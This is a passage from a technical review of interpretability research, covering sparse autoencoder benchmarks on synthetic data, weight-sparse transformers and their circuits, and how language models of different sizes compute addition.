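The general ranking held when the correlations, the firing probabilities and the depth of the hierarchy changed. But when magnitudes varied widely, standard L1 unexpectedly had the highest MCC of all five designs, and the two researchers don't know why.

### Patterns that also occur in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several results that match earlier findings from SAEs trained on language models:

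- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents despite mediocre reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- SAEs detect concepts less accurately than supervised probes.
- With more active latents, recall rises and precision falls.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well.

The pair take this as evidence that results on the benchmark carry over to real models. It is encouraging that one artificial dataset reproduces all five patterns, but the pair knew about them in advance and deliberately included difficulties known to trouble SAEs, such as hierarchy. Correctly predicting something nobody had yet seen in a language model would be stronger evidence. Their new finding about Matching Pursuit is hard to check in a language model because researchers can't set the amount of superposition in an existing model.

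### A flaw of design or a lack of room?

An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent, so the low scores might reflect too few latents rather than poor design.

An SAE can score perfectly on MCC and F1 without having a latent for every feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits SAE metrics using the same synthetic data, includes an artificial SAE with the true directions and firings of the 4,096 most common features. This SAE scores 1 on both metrics, because neither penalises an SAE for features that have no latent.

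But having too few latents can still make an SAE mix features during training. Suppose an SAE has one latent for two features with perpendicular directions. Feature 1 always fires with magnitude 1, and feature 2 fires half of the time, also with magnitude 1. The activations are then (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. If the latent points exactly along feature 1, the average squared error is 0.5. If it points along (0.85, 0.53), the error falls to about 0.19. Training to reduce the error therefore tilts the latent towards feature 2, and its cosine similarity to feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.85. Researchers call this mixing feature hedging.

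Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that they made the SAEs too narrow on purpose. They expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features, so they regard hedging as part of the problem designers need to solve. This is a good reason to use narrow SAEs in the benchmark. But because their experiments don't vary the number of latents, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the SAEs' design and how much from having too few latents.

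A later experiment helps separate the two. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026), an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly modified the Matryoshka design and tested it on the benchmark, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. With the number of latents still at 4,096, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, about the same as the probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

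One of the most successful changes replaced the single-step calculation of latents with a few rounds of correction. The SAE makes a first estimate, reconstructs the activation, and uses the error to adjust the estimate. The agent adapted this from a 2010 paper that Chanin had not known about. With more than three rounds, explained variance increased but the latents matched the true features less well, much as in Matching Pursuit.

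In the comments, Bart Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different addition, also developed by AI agents. It runs only after training and switches off any active latent whose removal would barely change the reconstruction. The low F1 was therefore mostly due to poor design, since better designs nearly eliminated the problem without extra capacity.

The answer for MCC is different. Chanin also trained only the directions of an SAE with 4,096 latents and supplied the true firings, so every latent was active at exactly the right times. The MCC still reached only about 0.87. The original Matryoshka SAE fell 0.22 short of a perfect score, and about 0.13 of that gap therefore seems to come from training too few latents to minimise reconstruction error. Both results can hold at once. In the hedging example, the tilted latent is active exactly when feature 1 fires, so its F1 is perfect even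 though its direction is wrong.

The agent tried many ideas on the same synthetic dataset used for the final scores, and Chanin suspects that part of the gain is specific to that dataset. He had not yet found a clear improvement on language models, where the iterative correction seemed to fail at the setting that had worked best on synthetic data.

### Enough latents for every feature

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. About 20 features fired in each sample, and the SAEs were set to use about as many latents. The features fired independently and had no hierarchy.

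In one version, every feature fired with probability 0.00625. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions matched a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents in every sample, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

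In the other version, firing probabilities ranged from about 6% down to 3 in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in practice. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the ones that fired most often. Rare features are easy to miss because they provide few examples and contribute little to the error, but three designs also failed in the first version, which had no rare features.

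These results show that a lack of latents cannot be the only cause of poor recovery. TopK's success also shows that the activations contained enough information to find nearly every direction, at least when all features were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their setup as simplified and expect more realistic data to be harder. But their setup is much harder than SynthSAEBench in one respect, because its features overlap more. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√100 = 0.1. When 20 features of magnitude 1 are present, their overlaps add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to the reading of any other feature. By this rough estimate, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above 1, as high as that of a feature that is present. In SynthSAEBench, the noise is only about √34/√768 ≈ 0.21 of a typical magnitude, so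 almost no absent feature would have a reading that high. The very low recovery rates may therefore depend on how tightly Korznikov and colleagues packed their features.

They also ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench and scored them by the average similarity between true features and their closest latents. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka came last here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best in a comparison that did not include plain TopK. The two sets of results therefore conflict on Matryoshka's ranking, but not on TopK's first place.

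Differences in scoring may explain some of the disagreement. If the average covers all 16,384 true features, as the definition suggests, an SAE loses points for every feature without a latent, while MCC counts only matched pairs. The training also differed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a term to Matryoshka's loss to revive inactive latents and adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data. The results are too sensitive to such choices to establish which design is best in general. On activations from a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues found no sign of TopK's advantage.

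### Is the linear view of features safe?

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that features are directions whose contributions add together. SynthSAEBench generates activations for which this assumption is true by construction, and SAEs still make mistakes on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs rather than the hypothesis, which is often blamed when SAEs do badly on language models.

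The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. SAEs clearly can fail on perfectly linear features, and the experiment with 3,200 latents shows that some designs do so even when correlations, hierarchy and limited capacity are ruled out as causes. But this doesn't show that language models' features are linear. A real model could have features that aren't single directions, and SAEs could also be bad at finding the ones that are.

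When the best SAE had an F1 of 0.88 on ideal data, its flaws were an obvious explanation for poor results elsewhere. If the improved SAEs, which score 0.97 or more, still perform poorly on language models, false assumptions in the synthetic data become a more likely explanation. The data assumes linearity, and the program picks feature directions regardless of which features fire together. Sibling features in SynthSAEBench never fire together, and the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* tended to place such features in opposite directions. Nobody has shown whether that arrangement would make the features easier or harder for an SAE to find.

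Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the correlations and the hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They suggest building synthetic models on other hypotheses, such as features that lie along curved surfaces, and checking which models make SAEs behave most like they do on language models. This comparison would directly test the linear view, which the current benchmark is based on.

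## Weight-sparse models and bridges to ordinary ones

No model uses the features in SynthSAEBench, and researchers imposed the circuits in InterpBench. Another way to narrow the gap is to let a model learn its own circuits through ordinary training, but with so few connections that researchers can trace the circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team didn't know the circuits in advance, so they still had to find and test them.

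### Training with few connections

In a dense transformer, every MLP neuron reads from and writes to every dimension, or channel, of the residual stream. The model can therefore spread one concept over hundreds of channels without needing more connections. Limiting each neuron to a few connections favors representing each concept in one or a few places.

After every training update, Gao and colleagues keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02 and the limit is two nonzero weights, the second and fourth become zero. If the next update moves the second weight from 0 to −0.4, that weight is kept and the 0.3 becomes zero. The model can therefore change which connections it uses as it learns. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and usually falls to its target over the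 first half of training.

The models' activations are also mildly sparse, with about a quarter nonzero at each point where the team enforces sparsity. One dense component, a table, adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens.

Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 channels. They were trained on code generated by two OpenAI language models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of real code. They are therefore much more general than the models in InterpBench, but much narrower than ordinary language models.

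### Twenty tasks and a search for the smallest circuit

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. The table shows six of them.

| Task | Choice | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| `single_double_quote` | `')` or `")` | The quote that opened the string |
| `bracket_counting` | `]` or `]]` | Whether the list is nested |
| `set_or_string` | `.add` or `+=` | Whether a variable holds a set or a string |
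| `for_while` | `in` or `:` | Whether the loop is a `for` or a `while` loop |
| `with_open` | `r` or `w` | Whether the file's name suggests reading or writing |
| `enumerate_range` | `enumerate` or `range` | Whether the loop has one variable or two |

For each task, the team pruned the model to a small circuit. Each node in the circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These units are much finer than those in the TinySQL circuits, where the smallest attention unit is a whole head.

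Every node gets a switch, and gradient descent learns which switches to leave on by minimising

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is off keeps its average activation over the pretraining data. The target loss is normally 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.15 ≈ 86% for the right answer. The search is intensive, with 256 pruning runs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task.

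At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Increasing a model's width while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width made circuits smaller but predictions worse.

The main measure of circuit size may favour sparse models because it counts edges. In a dense model, ten channels and ten neurons have 100 edges between them, but they would have only about one if 1% of the weights were nonzero and randomly placed. However, a replication described below counted nodes instead and also found smaller circuits in sparse models in most cases.

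Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. Sufficiency is almost guaranteed, because the search selects circuits that reach the target loss with everything else ablated. Necessity is a more independent test, and performance on the task collapsed when the team ablated only the circuit's nodes.

### How the model closes a string

The team examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

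1. The first MLP has two relevant neurons. One is positive at any opening quote and acts as a quote detector. The other is positive at a double quote and negative at a single quote, so it records the type.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends mainly to the opening quote and copies the type from there.

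Suppose the type neuron is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. The head then adds roughly that value to the last token's residual stream. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following the weights, without examples of the task. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the pretraining data, but some also respond to other things.

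The circuit for tracking a variable's type is harder to explain fully, and Gao and colleagues offer only a partial explanation. In their account, when code begins with `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` to the `set()` token. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type. This resembles the induction mechanism in some of the recall models.

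### A failure on long lists

The circuit for nested lists has 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplified form:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
2. A head in layer 2 averages the detector over all tokens so far and writes the result to one residual channel, which represents the depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the depth with a threshold. Above the threshold, it raises the score of `]]`.

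An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. If the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. But two brackets among 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

Gao and colleagues found this failure in the unpruned model. On longer lists, the depth channel weakened and the model stopped predicting `]]`. They also produced the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which raised the average and made the model close two brackets.

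Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. In interpretability, a mechanism found in one model rarely leads to a correct prediction about another. The evidence for a shared mechanism is still indirect, because a dense model could do worse on long lists for other reasons, such as having seen few of them in training. The comment with unmatched brackets would test dense models more specifically, since a general weakness on long inputs wouldn't explain why extra brackets produce `]]`. Researchers could also look for an averaged depth signal inside the dense models and change it.

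This circuit is small partly because the team removed some redundant parts by hand, rescaling two activations to compensate. The simplified description also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network. One of the omitted heads does nearly the same averaging as the head in layer 2. The prediction about long lists is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the prediction held with all these parts in place.

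### Pruning can find a circuit the model does not use

A small circuit can do a task well without showing how the original model does it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained two-layer models on SimpleStories and repeated the main comparison between sparse and ordinary models on three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On the third, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

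Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. Given an opening such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for producing "she" or "he". Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so pruning had evidently assembled a new mechanism from existing parts of the model.

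Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was still right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have mostly followed the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always gave the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender.

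Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One node responded to male names in the original model but to female names in the pruned one. In a different circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The head still worked because the search had kept only value channels that respond almost exclusively to names.

Drori blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. Drori's experiments used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful but would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for choosing a pronoun. The results therefore don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong, but they do show that small size and low task loss don't prove that a circuit is right.

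Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In this stricter test, supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other inputs instead of their averages, and nodes that supposedly have the same meaning must be interchangeable. As another remedy, a commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate so as to maximize the loss. A circuit that works only because the errors from many ablations happen to cancel out would then fail.

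### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues also want to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They train a new sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate between its activations and those of the dense model. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP, with an encoder f that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder g that does the reverse. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the residual channels of another working model, so the latents come with connections between them.

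Let h_d and h_s be the dense and sparse activations at a given bridge, and y_d the dense model's final output. Training adds three terms to the usual next-token loss, each summed over all bridges:

- **Translation:** NMSE(f(h_d), h_s) + NMSE(g(h_s), h_d), where NMSE is a normalised squared error. The encoder and decoder should each predict the other model's activations.
- **Dense to sparse:** KL(y_d, y_d→s). The dense model runs as far as the bridge, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes. The result should match the dense model's normal output.
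- **Sparse to dense:** KL(y_d, y_s→d). The sparse model starts and the dense model finishes, with the same target.

The last two terms are needed because a translation with a small error can still lose something that later layers depend on. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense parts, but four layers, each with an attention part and an MLP, already give 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues include only those with a single switch from one model to the other.

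To edit the dense model, a researcher chooses a channel in the sparse model's circuit and measures how its activation differs between two conditions. The change to the dense activations is

Δh_d = s × (a_target − a_current) × r

where r is the row of the decoder for that channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and s is a strength from 0 to 1. If a channel is 2 for a double quote and −2 for a single quote, and r is (0.5, −0.1), a change at half strength from double to single is 0.5 × (−4) × (0.5, −0.1) = (−1, 0.2).

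The team tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they edited the quote-type channel in a prompt with a double-quoted string, and the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, the model had to write a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. The chosen channel was strongly negative on lines that begin with words like `if` and `while`. Moving the channel towards its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker than in the first task.

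These edits show that the later parts of the dense model respond to the translated directions in roughly the expected way, but the dense model may still use a different circuit to calculate the quote type, because two models can compute the same information differently. The bridge may also not be necessary for finding such a direction, since the difference between the dense model's average activations for the two kinds of string might work just as well. Both experiments are preliminary, and the researchers chose the nodes by hand.

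Some behavioural evidence suggests that sparse and dense models are alike. Gao and colleagues found that both have trouble with largely the same tokens, and that the correlation was about as strong as between dense models trained from different random starting points. But unpredictable text can make a token hard for any model.

### Describing individual weights

Circuit pruning explains only what a weight does for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters across the whole training distribution. They set one MLP weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

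They scored each rule f by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0) / (CE_ablated − CE_0)

inverse = 1 − (CE_not f − CE_0) / (CE_ablated − CE_0)

CE is the prediction loss, and CE_0 is its value in the intact model. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies gives 2.001, and restoring it only everywhere else gives 2.0095. Recovery is 0.9 and inverse is 0.05. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.9, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically, because it would recover the effect just by being broad.

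The table gives rates for nonzero weights of all effect sizes. Of those with a large effect on the loss, about 20 to 30% passed in the sparse models, compared with 0 to 3% in the dense ones. To count as robust, a description must hold up reliably over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
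| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Even between these two, dense weights may be harder to describe partly because each one has so little effect by itself. Dense models had very few high-impact weights, and the sample from Pythia had none. When removing a weight barely changes the loss, noise can easily hide a pattern.

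The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Most descriptions were simple checks on one token or its neighbours. In one neuron that responds to numbers, for example, separate input weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that such a description identifies when a weight matters, not what it computes.

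### Cost and attempts to go further

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that do this run about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones, but they are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. The team doesn't expect this kind of sparse model ever to be as efficient as dense models, so it considers it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

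They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. The 20 tasks are simple by design, and the three circuits examined by hand were among the easiest to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that large parts of these models remain unexplained. More complex behaviour could require circuits too large to read.

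In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) applied the same kind of training to transformers with the same depth and width as most of OpenAI's models, but with much milder sparsity (25 to 90% of weights were zero). The models predicted the next step in short, program-generated logical proofs. Groups of connections in the dense model's circuits overlapped little with those in the 75% sparse model's, sometimes hardly more than by chance. Attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but that overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. A sparse model's circuit is therefore not a reliable guide to the circuit of a dense model trained on the same task.

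*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each intermediate dimension reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron. The team applied the method to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small.

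Accumulated approximation errors left the full GPT-2 replacement with a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning its nonzero values reduced this to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained sparsely from scratch with as many nonzero weights. The replacement needed 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch. The replacement's circuits passed the test of necessity on all four tasks, while the sparsely trained model's circuits failed on two, where ablating them did little or no harm. However, the sparsely trained model was a poor stand-in for OpenAI's sparsest models, because about 32% of its weights were nonzero and it had no activation sparsity.

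In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) left the weights dense and reduced the number of earlier tokens each head can draw on. They fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters until fewer than 0.5% of the possible links between tokens remained, with little increase in loss. On a copying task, 9 heads explained 90% of the fine-tuned GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. The method works at a much larger scale than weight-sparse training, but it simplifies only attention. Fine-tuning can also reorganise the model's connections, so the smaller circuit may not be the one the original model used.

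Another option is to limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on TinyStories in which each MLP can use only 8 of its 8,192 neurons per token. Language-model descriptions of these neurons were 87% accurate at predicting when they would be active, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The neurons' output directions can be read from the weights, so researchers can also use the model to test feature-finding methods on natural language. A sparse autoencoder's directions had an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones, compared with 0.71 for a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.

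## Do mechanisms found in small models recur in large ones?

OpenAI's weight-sparse model and dense models of similar ability failed on the same long lists, which suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one. To find out whether a large model uses the algorithm seen in a small one, researchers have to examine the large model's internals and intervene on them. The result is most informative when the small model's algorithm and a plausible alternative predict different answers.

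Addition is the best-studied case. Researchers have worked out in detail how some very small transformers add, and several teams have run intervention experiments on addition in pretrained language models with billions of parameters.

### Addition by rotation in a one-layer transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where numbers return to 0 after 112, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The model first memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, and began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 training steps.

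From the weights and activations, the team worked out that the model adds by rotation. It places each number on several circles. On circle k, the number a has the angle

360° × k × a / 113

On circle 14, ignoring full turns, 70 has an angle of 242.1° and 60 has an angle of 156.1°. Their sum is 398.2°, which is one full turn plus 38.2°, the angle of 17.

The model works with the sines and cosines of these angles. Its attention and MLP layers combine them according to the identity

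cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. The last step compares the result with every possible answer c. On each circle, c scores the cosine of the angle between a + b and c, so the correct answer scores 1.

The model adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The table shows three possible answers to 70 + 60, with every circle given the same weight for simplicity.

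| Circle | 17 (correct) | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Circles 14 and 42 hardly distinguish 25 from 17, but circle 35 rules it out.

The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any one of the five circles from the model's output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was noise.

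Rotation is only one of the ways small networks add, and Zhong and colleagues found that training settings can lead to a different one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that one-layer networks without attention used a number of circles equal to about half the modulus, which would be about 56 for a modulus of 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

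Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found a different method for ordinary addition of longer numbers. Their one-layer transformer processes each digit in a separate stream and uses different algorithms for different digit positions. Work on small models therefore suggested at least two very different algorithms that a language model might use to add.

### Waves in pretrained models

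In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 XL represents numbers on circles when it adds them, although ordinary sums don't wrap around to zero and so give it no obvious reason to. They fine-tuned the model, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy.

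The team translated the output of each attention layer and MLP into scores for all possible answers, then used a Fourier transform to split these scores into waves. Short waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, along with some very long ones. For 15 + 93, the long waves favour numbers near 108, the wave with period 2 favours even numbers, and the wave with period 10 favours numbers ending in 8, so 108 is the only number that fits all of them.

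To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long or the short ones.

| Filtered part of the model | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs apparently estimate the size of the answer, and attention is mainly responsible for making it exact. The errors fit this explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. Filtering the short waves out of both parts did much more damage than filtering each separately would suggest, so each part can probably partly compensate for the other's loss.

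When the team trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums from random starting weights, the model reached 94.4% accuracy, had no prominent short waves and often missed the answer by one. GPT-2 small reached 54% when trained the same way. But when the team gave GPT-2 small the token vectors from its pretrained version and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretraining had already arranged the numbers in waves, and the new layers learned to use them. A researcher who trains a model from scratch on addition may therefore explain a mechanism that pretrained models don't use.

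Mechanisms found in small models do not always recur in large ones. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the tokenizer determines whether periodic features appear in models that learn addition from scratch, and that when each number is a single token, the outcome can vary with the optimizer. It also warns that similar representations of numbers in two models can function in fundamentally different ways.

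Zhou and colleagues also found the short waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without any fine-tuning, using prompts with four solved examples. They could not examine the internals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but every error these models made was a multiple of 10, which they took as a sign of the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, because a model that adds digit by digit and fails to carry is also off by a multiple of 10.

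### A clock or a bag of heuristics?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made the strongest claim that small and large models share an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They argue that each model represents a number *a* by nine values: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix because a straight line combined with a circle makes a helix.

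The models would then add by rotating, as the one-layer transformer does. On the circle with period 10, 36 has an angle of 216° and 59 has an angle of 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, and 180° is the angle of every number that ends in 5.

To test the representation, the pair ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the helix values for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the complete original activation. The nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by only 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It is less complete for some other tasks. In multiplication by 1.5, for example, the nine directions raised the logit by 6.65 and the helix by 5.16.

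In GPT-J, a small number of attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these MLPs use the trigonometric identities to combine the two helices, but they could not isolate the calculation. That step would make GPT-J's algorithm the same as the small model's, so they have shown a shared representation but only a plausible shared algorithm. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama uses a different type of MLP, which multiplies two sets of values together.

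In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. Single neurons respond to simple patterns, and each slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit. For 226 − 68, one neuron in the 8B model responds because the result is between 150 and 180, while others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many such small contributions add up to a high score for 158.

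About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for the 8B model to do arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one pattern from the team's list. To check that the patterns matter, the team switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. Switching off several relevant patterns at once did much more damage.

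The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers carries the same information as a wave with period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 helps to estimate the size of the answer, as the long waves do. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part but think they give only a partial view of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses together. They disagree mostly about whether the neurons form an organised calculation or a loose collection of rules.

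Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku supports parts of both accounts. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method that replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable approximation and traces which features lead to an answer. For 36 + 59, one path in Claude estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

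The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to supply the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

This combination of a rough estimate and an exact last digit closely resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. But a memorised table of last digits is a different mechanism from rotation, even though both give 5 as the last digit of 6 + 9. A method that describes activations as a few separate features might divide a smooth circle into separate points, which makes the two mechanisms hard to tell apart.

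### Six months after August

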